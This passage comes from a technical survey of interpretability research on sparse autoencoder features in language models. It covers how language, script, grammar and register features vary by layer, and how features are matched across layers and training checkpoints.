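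The total of 540 is small partly because of the method. These SAEs allow at most 32 active features per token, so fewer than 320 features in a layer can fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens. How the count varies across layers is more informative than the total, because the cutoffs and SAE settings were the same at every layer.

Token identity could explain some of that profile. When Andrylie and colleagues examined one English sentence, the English features in layers 0 to 2 fired mainly on function words such as "has", "the" and "of". Those in layers 4 to 8 fired on phrases and common word combinations, and those in layer 15 fired on almost the whole sentence. A feature that fires on nearly every English token is unlikely to be a detector for one word, but it might still respond to letter sequences typical of English.

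The team tested whether the features could identify the language of texts from a separate dataset. Llama's features did almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. This shows that the features' selectivity carries over to new text. They could still be responding to spelling, though, because a language's characteristic words and letters also reliably identify it.

The method also ignores how strongly a feature fires. It classed one feature at layer 8 as Japanese, although the feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. The score measures only how often a feature fires, and this one presumably fired on many more Japanese tokens.

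Spelling is a less likely explanation for the widely shared features. Eight of the 15 languages use the Latin alphabet, so a feature shared by nine or more must respond to at least two scripts. But such a feature need not represent meaning, because features for punctuation, numbers or a token's position in the text could also fire often in every language.

### Overlap between translations

To test whether shared features respond to shared content, researchers can compare a text with its translation. Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread. The team took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had a Claude model translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once. For each layer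 and pair of languages, the team then calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The team also calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline to account for features that fire on almost any text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese.

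Shared spelling can't easily explain the overlap between English and Chinese. Names and numbers that stay the same in translation might contribute, and the baseline doesn't correct for them because unrelated paragraphs contain different ones. But features for particular tokens should raise the overlap most in the earliest layers, where the overlap was low.

The two measures treat rare features differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding in Llama, where widely shared features were most common in early to middle layers and language-specific ones were scarce at the start. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features at layer 0, of which 90 each respond to a particular English word and 10 respond to punctuation. Its French translation activates the same 10 and another 90 for French words. The overlap is 10 out of 190, or about 5%, so the layer looks highly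 language-specific. But SAE-LAPE would drop all 180 word features as too rare and might count the 10 punctuation features as shared.

Both findings can therefore be true, although the models and dictionaries also differ. The overlap measure is better evidence that a layer represents the same content in the same way across languages, because it compares texts with the same meaning. SAE-LAPE is better for finding features that mark a language throughout a text. With both methods, the most language-specific processing appears near the output, where the model has to produce words in one language.

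The overlap measure also has a weakness, which Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) at Anthropic investigated in *Circuits Updates*. They noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text. This may be because longer texts give unrelated or spurious features more chances to fire in both versions, or because the model builds up a fuller, shared representation of the meaning as it reads.

To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last. Sentences don't get longer on average over a paragraph, so spurious features should affect both comparisons equally. The features usually overlapped more for the last sentences than for the first, while for unrelated paragraphs they overlapped more for the first. Both results favour the idea that the model builds up meaning as it processes the text, though they presented the results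 as preliminary.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a similar pattern for a single topic, toxic text. For each language, the researchers ranked features by their association with toxicity and measured how much the top-ranked sets overlapped. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, but it varied considerably between pairs of languages.

### Language or script

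A feature that fires only on Hindi text may be responding to the language or to its usual script, Devanagari. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They romanized text in non-Latin scripts, converting it into Latin letters while keeping the words and their order. They then ran SAE-LAPE separately on the original and romanized versions and compared the resulting sets of features.

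In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the sets (shared features divided by total features) was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero, so the model wasn't simply treating anything in Latin letters as English. Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet, had a higher overlap with its own converted version.

The overlap between scripts was low at every layer for SAE features and did not rise in the middle layers. For the model's individual neurons, it rose to about 0.3 around layer 9. Two sets of 100 features with an overlap of 0.3 share about 46, so Verma and colleagues' description of the sets as nearly disjoint is too strong for the upper end of this range.

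Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but preserves the script and the words. The overlap with the original features often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Japanese and Korean, and was somewhat lower for several languages written in Latin letters. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the features depended on letters or particular tokens, and some in the Latin-script languages also depended on nearby words.

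Besides changing the script, romanization produces unfamiliar strings that break into different, often shorter tokens, so rarity could account for some of the difference. To check whether the models failed to understand the romanized text, Verma and colleagues had them translate it. The larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, translated it fairly well but still had low overlap between scripts. This makes failure to understand an unlikely explanation, but differences in tokens and their frequency could still contribute.

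*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian as a cleaner test. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a model has probably been trained on plenty of ordinary text in each script.

Even if the features found by Verma and colleagues depend on script, most of the model's features may not. SAE-LAPE selects features that fire much more often in some languages than in others, and script is one of the most obvious differences between languages. It also leaves out rare features, so it would miss a feature for a concept such as "small", which fires rarely in every language. The flat profile for romanized text is therefore compatible with Anthropic's middle-layer peak, which includes such features.

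Verma and colleagues trained linear probes (simple predictors) on the features and could identify a language's family from early layers, but its sound system only from the deepest ones. A text model has to infer sounds indirectly, so this is some evidence that more abstract information is easier to read from deeper layers.

### When the model settles on a language

Language-specific features may be easy to find at one layer while a different layer determines the output language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction but badly in another. They then copied the residual-stream vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

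When the good run translated into English, copying its vector at layer 15 or 16 into the bad run often switched the bad run's output to English. At layer 16, a vector from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the vector carried a general push towards English and nothing specific to the sentence.

The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the matching vector gave the right answer 22% of the time at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a vector from a different question at layer 17 gave the right answer 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model settled on a particular language other than English only at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen model and in Llama-3.1-8B, though at different layers.

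The SAE features didn't match these stages. No set of features reproduced the switch to English in the middle layers. In later layers, features clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the vector at the last token didn't change the output language. The SAEs may cause part of the mismatch, because a reconstruction never captures the whole vector and the missing part could contain the signal. Either way, the layer with the clearest language features may not be the one where changing the vector affects the output language.

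### Word forms and sentence structure

In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) compared 104 grammatical and related phenomena as part of a method for watermarking generated text. They used 46,579 pairs of sentences that differ in one construction but have roughly the same meaning, such as an active sentence and its passive version. Each phenomenon appeared in texts from finance, biology, sports, fiction and news.

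They looked for features in the residual-stream SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2. Each feature received a score at its layer:

score = difference in average strength × purity × consistency

The difference compares sentences that contain the construction with those that don't. Purity reflects how often the feature fires more strongly on the sentence with the construction, and consistency is high if the difference is similar in all five subject areas. Harel-Canada and Sahai averaged the scores for each phenomenon at each layer and recorded where the average was highest:

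| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 26 | 42 |
| Layers searched | 2 to 14 | 2 to 22 |
| Usual peak for morphology (prefixes and suffixes) | Layer 7 or earlier | Layer 8 or earlier |
| Usual peak for syntax (sentence structure) | Layers 13 and 14 | Spread over layers 9 to 22 |

The order matches what linguists might expect, with parts of words before sentence structure. But both searches stopped just past the middle of each model. In the 2B model, the syntax peak is at the last layer searched, so the true peak could be later. In the 9B model, some of the peaks may also lie beyond layer 22.

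Testing five subject areas guards against features that respond to topic words. It doesn't remove the effect of spelling, because adding a suffix changes a word's letters and usually its tokens. Token detectors would therefore produce an early peak for morphology. Syntax pairs have a milder version of the same problem. An English passive normally adds a form of "be" and often "by", so a feature that detects either word could score well on every topic.

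The score may push the peaks towards later layers because it uses the raw difference in strength, which tends to grow with depth as the residual-stream vectors get longer. The early peak for morphology runs against this bias, so that finding is more secure than the others.

The wide spread of syntax peaks in the 9B model may also be partly due to the SAEs. Both models' dictionaries had about 16,000 features per layer, although the 9B model has larger activation vectors. Harel-Canada and Sahai report that many constructions had only a few features each in the smaller model but five to 15 weakly selective ones in the larger model. When the signal is divided among that many features, small differences between SAEs could move the peak from one layer to another.

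### Grammatical number

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number through the whole of Pythia-70M, a research model with only six layers. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP part and on the embedding matrix. Their test inputs were pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...". The model has to continue each opening with a singular or plural verb.

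To find candidate features, they used Cliff's delta, which compares a feature's strengths in the plural and singular sentences:

delta = share of comparisons where the plural strength is higher − share where it is lower

A delta of 1 means every plural strength is above every singular one, and 0 means neither tends to be higher. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. They then set each feature to its strength in the other sentence of the pair and tested whether this affected the model's choice of verb.

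Features for plural nouns were already present in the embedding matrix and in the output of layer 0's MLP. In Pythia-70M, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. It can mark "men" as plural only because "men" is a different token from "man".

Several of these features also responded more to some kinds of noun than to others. One fired most strongly on people and organisations, such as "women", "workers" and "companies", and another mainly on objects, such as "balloons", "lamps" and "cameras".

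Features that select a plural verb appeared in later attention layers, and token identity can't explain them. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured these features at the last token of the prompt, which is the same in both sentences of a pair. In one pair, that token is "bites" whether the subject is "man" or "men", so any difference in the features must have come from the earlier noun through attention.

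The researchers traced one such connection from a plural-noun feature in layer 0's MLP output to a plural-verb feature in layer 5's attention output. When they set the noun feature in plural sentences to the strength it has in singular ones, the verb feature moved about 75% of the way to its own singular strength.

Common verbs could have distorted these tests, because a feature might affect only "is" and "are". To reduce this risk, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared the probabilities the model gave to the two forms in each of 367 pairs of verb forms. They used the logarithms of the probabilities so that a few very frequent verbs would not dominate the result.

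They also found a feature in layer 4's MLP output that made plural verbs more likely when they activated it. But the model didn't use this feature for the sentences they were studying. In "The man that the dogs see", the feature depended on whether "dogs" was singular or plural, while the next verb has to agree with "man". Changing the output by activating a feature therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature for a given task.

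In Pythia-70M, nearly all the noun features responded to plurals, and singular seemed to be the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov found the same asymmetry in the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where only one of the features that affected the verb was a singular feature. They did not trace grammatical number through the later layers of these larger models, so the evidence for the sequence from noun features to verb features comes only from Pythia-70M, which has six layers.

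### Informal register

The same word can be formal or casual depending on its context. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used this to study informal register, the casual style that includes slang. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They recorded features only at the word itself, which is spelled the same in both uses, so its spelling can't distinguish the two meanings.

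The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9 and 20 of 42. For each language, Kialy and colleagues subtracted the share of literal uses on which a feature fired from the share of slang uses, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. They then compared the lists:

| Measure | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Features on all three lists | 9 | 10 |
| Features on exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
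| Features on only one list | 209 | 210 |
| Average cosine similarity of the features on all three lists | 0.065 | 0.152 |
| The same similarity relative to a random baseline | 4.3 times | 7.8 times |
| Features active on at least 5% of slang tokens | 892 | 169 |

The features common to all three languages are unlikely to be a coincidence. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The number of shared features hardly changed between layers, but their decoder directions were more alike at layer 20. Even there they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.152, or an angle of about 81 degrees.

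Using the same word in both conditions controls for spelling and the word's overall frequency, but not for topic or mood, because people use "fire" as slang in different kinds of sentences from those about burning buildings. Shuffling the labels doesn't help with this, since it removes every difference between the two groups at once. The Hebrew data contain only 18 different words and the Russian data only 15, so a few common ones could strongly influence the lists.

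The fall from 892 active features to 169 may come partly from the SAEs, which can have a different L0 at each layer. Comparing slang and literal uses of the same words within each layer avoids that problem, because both kinds of sentence go through the same SAE. The slang uses activated more features than the literal ones at layer 9 but fewer at layer 20, and a difference in L0 alone can't explain that reversal.

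The model wrote more casually when Kialy and colleagues added the shared features' average direction to the residual stream. It did so in the three original languages and, at layer 20, in six others, including Japanese and Amharic. In the original languages, the effect was somewhat stronger at layer 9 than at layer 20, even though the features were less alike at layer 9. Layer 31 had too little activity at the chosen words to include, so the comparison covers only two layers and can't show where in the model informal register first appears or peaks.

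## Matching features between separately trained layers

The tests with chosen inputs show how many features of a given kind each layer has, but not whether a feature at layer 20 is the same as one at layer 19. Separately trained SAEs share no numbering, so feature 500 at one layer is unrelated to feature 500 at the next. Researchers have to match features between the two SAEs before they can say that a feature persists, appears or vanishes.

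Some features continue almost unchanged through several layers. Their number is much less certain, because the count depends on the similarity measure, the cutoff and the SAEs. A feature without a match may be new, or it may be a narrower or differently divided version of an earlier one.

### Measures of similarity

Decoder cosine similarity compares the directions that two features add to the reconstruction. For decoder directions u and v,

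cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers can calculate it from the SAE weights alone, but it doesn't show whether the features fire on the same tokens. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the directions for verbs and for French had a cosine similarity of 0.6 despite their unrelated meanings.

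The other common measures compare activations on the same text. Activation correlation (Pearson correlation) is high if the two strengths rise and fall together. Jaccard similarity, co-firing necessity and co-firing sufficiency consider only whether each feature fires. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens the earlier feature fires on 100, the later one on 50, and both on 45:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
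|---|---|---|---|
| Co-firing necessity | How often the earlier feature fired when the later one did | 45 / 50 | 0.90 |
| Co-firing sufficiency | How often the later feature fired when the earlier one did | 45 / 100 | 0.45 |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens where both fired, divided by tokens where at least one did | 45 / 105 | 0.43 |
| Binary correlation | Pearson correlation, counting firing as 1 and not firing as 0 | (10,000 × 45 − 100 × 50) / √(100 × 9,900 × 50 × 9,950) | 0.63 |

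The later feature looks like a narrower version of the earlier one, since it rarely fires on tokens where the earlier one doesn't. But with a correlation threshold of 0.95, the earlier feature counts as vanished and the later one as new. Even if the later feature fired only where the earlier one did, their binary correlation would be at most 0.71. A high correlation threshold will therefore miss a match when a feature becomes much narrower.

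The SAEs can also produce such differences when nothing in the model has changed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) analyses two ways this happens. One is splitting, where one SAE has a single feature and another divides that feature's tokens among several features with the same decoder direction. Each of the narrower features has a cosine of 1 with the original but a correlation below 1.

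In absorption, one SAE has separate features for a general property, such as "animal", and a specific one, such as "dog". The other SAE uses its "animal" feature only for animals other than dogs and has one combined feature for dogs. If the two original directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

Splitting also causes problems for one-to-one matching, in which each feature can have only one match. If a feature splits into five, four of them are left unmatched or matched poorly. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares different models, also uses many-to-one matching, in which several features can share a match.

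### Passing through, appearing and disappearing

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, about six billion pairs. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and Bloom's SAEs, and counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some feature in the next layer.

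An experimenter chose that threshold by looking at random pairs of features near a given correlation, judging from their labels whether the two features meant the same thing, then raising or lowering the threshold and repeating the test. The labels came from GPT-3.5 and were sometimes wrong. For example, one feature was labelled as about padding and cushioning but fired on the words "pad" and "pads".

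At the 0.95 threshold, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, a share that rose to 80% in the later layers. Other features could persist for several layers. One feature related to panic continued from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of at least 0.96, even though its label changed from "Terms related to panic and anxiety" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

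Many of the features counted as appearing or disappearing had a fairly similar feature in the adjacent layer. For instance, a feature for long number sequences at layer 8 had a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9. Because this was below the chosen threshold, the first feature was counted as disappearing and the second as new.

A looser test on the same SAEs, with a decoder cosine threshold of 0.3, gave a different result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a sharp break between layers 0 and 1, but 60–70% of features persisted at later transitions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a much lower rate in a model of single cells, where only 2–3% of features match one in the next layer.

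Differences between SAEs can account for a large share of unmatched features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of dictionaries for the same model that have the same width but allow different numbers of active features. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 76% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, and 50% matched in dictionaries of 32,768. The average number of active features also changes with depth in Bloom's set, so differences between the SAEs could explain some of the turnover in GPT-2 small and some of its rise in later layers.

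### Combining and specialising

Features that appear at a layer sometimes look like combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues searched for later features with exactly two earlier neighbours whose necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999. They counted a feature as firing when it reached at least 20% of its maximum strength.

High necessity for both neighbours resembles an AND gate, because the later feature fires only when both earlier ones do. For example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia had two neighbours at layer 1, one that responded to the Baltic region and one that responded to place names, especially Estonian ones. High sufficiency resembles an OR gate, because either earlier feature is enough to make the later one fire. At layer 0, one feature responded to organisations with "Life" in their names and another to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".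 When either fired, a layer 1 feature for "Life" almost always fired too.

Neither search fully tests for a gate, because a true AND gate must also fire every time both inputs do, and a true OR gate must stay off when neither input fires. The "Life" example could also arise because the layer 0 SAE splits a feature that the layer 1 SAE keeps whole.

Balcells and colleagues looked for longer chains by linking highly similar features into a network and using an algorithm to find closely connected groups. In one group, a layer 2 feature fired on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a layer 4 feature fired on it only in court cases. They give such cases as examples and don't report how common they are.

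A feature without a match could also still be present in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. It should then appear in that SAE's error term, the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this on features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature at the next layer. They measured how far the error extended along these features' decoder directions and found no sign of the missing features.

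They conclude that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because of splitting or merging, but they checked only the next SAE's error term. If that SAE rebuilds the old direction accurately from several other features, the error will be small even though the information is still in the residual stream. Every layer adds to the stream, so a direction disappears only if something cancels it out.

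The team also ablated earlier features to see whether the links were causal. On average, this affected the later feature more when the two features were more similar, but the relation was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity. The team may have missed some real links because it ablated one feature at a time, and a similar feature could have taken over the ablated feature's role.

### Pairing whole dictionaries

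Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the best one-to-one pairing of two whole dictionaries. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on its residual stream. For the decoder directions, the method finds the pairing that minimises

total distance = sum over all pairs of ‖d − d′‖²

where d and d′ are the directions of the two paired features. In the full version, the distance also includes the encoder weights and offsets. Using only the decoder directions worked about as well, while using only the encoder weights worked poorly.

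Residual-stream vectors grow longer with depth, but the decoder vectors in these SAEs all have similar lengths. The JumpReLU thresholds reflect the growth instead, so Balagansky and colleagues moved that information into the weights, which they call folding. If a feature has a threshold of 2 and a strength of 6 on some token, folding divides the encoder weights and offset by 2 and doubles the length of the decoder vector. The threshold becomes 1 and the strength becomes 3, but the feature's contribution to the reconstruction stays the same because its decoder vector is twice as long.

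A language model then compared the labels of paired features and rated them as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the ratings. The model rated almost no pairs in the early layers as the same, but the number rose after layer 10. For features from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually with distance and remained substantial for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the poor early matches to uneven L0, which was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4 in the SAEs they used. When they switched to SAEs with more similar L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better. Part of the apparent change in early layers therefore comes from the SAEs. But L0 stays between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, where the labels still rarely agreed, so uneven L0 can't fully explain the poor matches. They also suggest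 that early features may be harder to label because they respond to several unrelated things.

The matching algorithm also affects how many pairs of similar features researchers find. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports a method that found more pairs with similar meanings than earlier methods did, both for consecutive layers and for the first and last layers.

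Balagansky and colleagues also tested whether matched features could be used to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, replaced each active feature with its match at the next, and used the next layer's decoder to predict the stream there. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction error only slightly, but at later layers reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction worked just as well. The result therefore shows that the stream changes little across one late layer, but not that the matches are correct.

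### Tracing a feature to its source

A match between two residual-stream features doesn't show what the layer between them did. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, therefore compared each residual-stream feature with features from three possible sources: the previous residual stream, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. In each source, they found the feature with the highest decoder cosine. They interpret the results as follows:

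| Cosine with previous stream | Cosine with attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: the feature carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: the layer changed or strengthened an existing feature |
| Low | High | Newborn: the layer probably created the feature |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by this method |

Repeating this matching layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a feature through the whole model. One graph for Gemma 2 2B ends in a layer 24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. In the first six layers, the matched features concern experiments and abstract particle physics. At layer 7, the graph's feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with the preceding residual-stream feature, which concerns dark matter.

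Laptev and colleagues call the layer 7 feature "processed". But elsewhere they end a flow graph when the cosine similarity with the previous stream falls below 0.5. By that standard, the layer 7 feature would start a new graph. Whether a feature counts as changed or new is therefore partly a matter of choice.

The team then checked which of the matched source features were active on the same token as the target feature. Across Gemma's layers, the results fell roughly into three parts:

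- **Layers 0 to 5:** many features had no active match in any of the three sources.
- **Layers 6 to 15:** the pattern was more stable.
- **Layers 16 to 25:** a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous stream, while fewer came only from the MLP after layer 18.

The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar division, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16. The agreement between two models and two SAE families makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one training recipe. Attention accounted for many more features in Llama than in Gemma, but the team suspects its own attention SAEs for Gemma were poorly trained.

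Balcells and colleagues found more turnover in the late layers of GPT-2 small, while here late features carry over more often. The studies used different models and SAEs. They also used different tests, since a matching feature can be active without reaching a correlation of 0.95. These results don't show whether late layers generally keep more features than early ones.

The largest group in Gemma was features with no active match anywhere. These could arise from several features acting together, from information that attention brings from other tokens, or from matching errors. The same feature could also fall into different groups in different texts, so its origin can vary from token to token.

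To test for causal links, Laptev and colleagues removed matched features at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the best match switched off the target more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best. If the target had active matches in several places, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off, and some targets stayed active even then.

They also used the flow graphs to steer the model's output. When they tried to keep the model from writing about advanced physics, changing matched features across several layers worked better than changing only the features they had started with. Amplifying matched features across layers made a chosen topic more prominent, but often made the text less coherent. Neither result proves that matched features are the same feature, because we would expect features with similar directions to have similar effects.

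### Causal links that cosine similarity misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many strong causal links between features cosine matching would find. Instead of pairs, they looked for triples:

s + u → t

Here s is a feature of the residual stream before a layer, u is a feature of that layer's MLP output, and t is a feature of the stream afterwards. The full test covered layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer research model. Droste and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 33,024 features at the three sites and ran 20 million tokens through the model. To find combinations that predict t better than either feature alone, they calculated

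interaction score = (average t with s and u − average t with s − average t with u + overall average t) / standard deviation of t

Suppose t has an average strength of 6 when both s and u are active, 2 when s is active, 1.5 when u is active, and 0.5 overall. The numerator is then 6 − 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, so when both are active, t is 3 units stronger than it would be if the separate effects of s and u simply added up.

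They then ablated u on tokens where s and u were both active, subtracting u's contribution from the MLP output and encoding the resulting stream again. A triple counted as a strong causal transition if this changed t by at least two of its standard deviations in either direction. Finally, they checked whether t's decoder direction had a high cosine with that of s or u. A smaller test covered layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using the SAEs from McDougall and colleagues:

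| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong causal transitions | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Share with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Share with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, a cosine threshold of 0.7 would therefore miss most of the strong transitions. However, 70.2% of the 3,211 triples where u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples tested.

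The Gemma result is weaker. It covers only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, so it can't show what share of all strong transitions cosine matching would miss. Cosine similarity between u and t also worked better in Gemma. When the team ranked triples by that cosine alone, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the strong transitions it had found. Ranking by the cosine between s and t recovered only 13.8%.

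Subtracting u from the stream changes t's encoder output by an amount that depends on t's encoder row, not its decoder direction, which makes the low cosines less surprising. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the verb feature had the decoder direction (1, 0) and the encoder row (1, −0.75). Adding one unit of the French direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the verb feature's encoder output by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, even though the cosine between the two decoder directions is 0.6. Adding one unit of (0, 1) lowers the output by 0.75, even though that direction's cosine with the verb feature's decoder direction is 0. Decoder cosine therefore doesn't reliably show whether two features are linked.

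The threshold for a strong effect may also be lower than it seems. The formula appears to use the standard deviation over all tokens, including the many where t is inactive. If t fires with a strength of 5 on one token in 1,000, that standard deviation is about 0.16. A change of twice that, 0.32, would then count as strong, though it is about 6% of t's strength when active.

The ablation removes only u, so it doesn't show that t also depends on s. In a separate test, Droste and colleagues ablated s for 4,096 highly ranked pairs of s and u, and the strength of u changed substantially in 91.9% of them. This supports a causal link from s to u, but the full combination hasn't been tested directly. The same link between u and t can appear in several triples with different versions of s, so the 38,125 transitions are not all separate links.

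These results show that a feature with no close match in the previous stream or the MLP output may still depend strongly on features there. A feature can help produce another without resembling it. For example, features for the Baltic region and for place names can help activate one for Estonia. Cosine similarity may still be useful for finding features that persist.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) use a measure closer to this mechanism. They take the dot product of each encoder row at the next layer with each decoder direction at the current one, which approximates the effect of each current-layer feature on each next-layer feature. They also train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting at the output and working backwards, so less matching is needed afterwards.

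In eight language models, this produced stronger links between adjacent layers than seven other methods did. But because the training rewards such links, their strength isn't independent evidence that features persist in the model. Kaneko and colleagues therefore treat their ablation and steering tests as the main evidence for the method.

### Following features through training

Researchers face the same matching problem when they compare one layer at different points in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids it by training one shared dictionary on several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer and checkpoint, then matched the features.

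The researchers studied four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from the untrained model (step 0) to the final one (step 143,000). They paired features one to one by how strongly their activations correlated over 20,000 token positions, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a feature persistent if they could track it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

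In Pythia-160M, persistent features were rare and became rarer with depth:

| Layer | Active features at the end of training | Persistent features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 908 | 29 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 790 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 673 | 6 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 37 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 51 persistent features, 37 were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Features that fired on a wide range of tokens at that point were the most likely to last. Of the quarter that fired most broadly, 43% survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fired most narrowly.

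Persistent features fired on largely the same tokens from step 1,000 onward, but their decoder directions kept changing for most of the remaining training. At step 1,000, these directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. Matching by decoder cosine would therefore have treated many of these features as new at later checkpoints.

Stecher and colleagues also replaced all 51 persistent features with their average values at once, which raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats. Replacing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 nats, and the two uncertainty ranges overlap. Nearly all of the 0.90-nat increase came from 19 persistent features that were hard to label, many of which fired on fragments of characters. Replacing the other 32, which had clearer labels, had almost no effect, so persistence alone doesn't make a feature important.

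The SAEs trained on at most a few hundred thousand tokens each, compared with 8 billion for those of Droste and colleagues. Some features may seem to vanish between checkpoints only because of this short training. Still, the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12% when the team repeated the work with different random seeds.

At layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model's activations, measured without an SAE, changed at the same time. The average length of the residual-stream vectors rose from 62 to 99, while their largest single value fell from 108 to 15. The variation in the vectors also became concentrated in fewer directions, and their effective number of dimensions fell from 84 to 28, then to 13 by the end of training.

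Training the final SAE on ten times as much data increased the number of active features only from 37 to 38, so short training doesn't explain the collapse. But the original SAE also described the layer badly. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average. The activations at layer 11 did change, but the lack of persistent features there may only mean that this kind of SAE can't represent them.

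## One dictionary trained on several layers

Researchers can avoid matching features between layers by training one dictionary on all the layers. Feature 500, for example, is then the same dictionary entry at every layer, and its activations or decoder weights show how strong it is at each one. But researchers still have to choose a rule for what counts as the same feature at two layers, and that choice affects the results. With one design, features are active at many layers across all tokens but at only one or a few layers on any given token. With another, most features are strongest at one layer and often weaken gradually in the layers before and after it.

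### What counts as the same feature

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues treat each layer's vector as a separate training example. In a 12-layer model, every token therefore supplies 12 examples, and a single encoder and decoder handle all of them:

f = TopK(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

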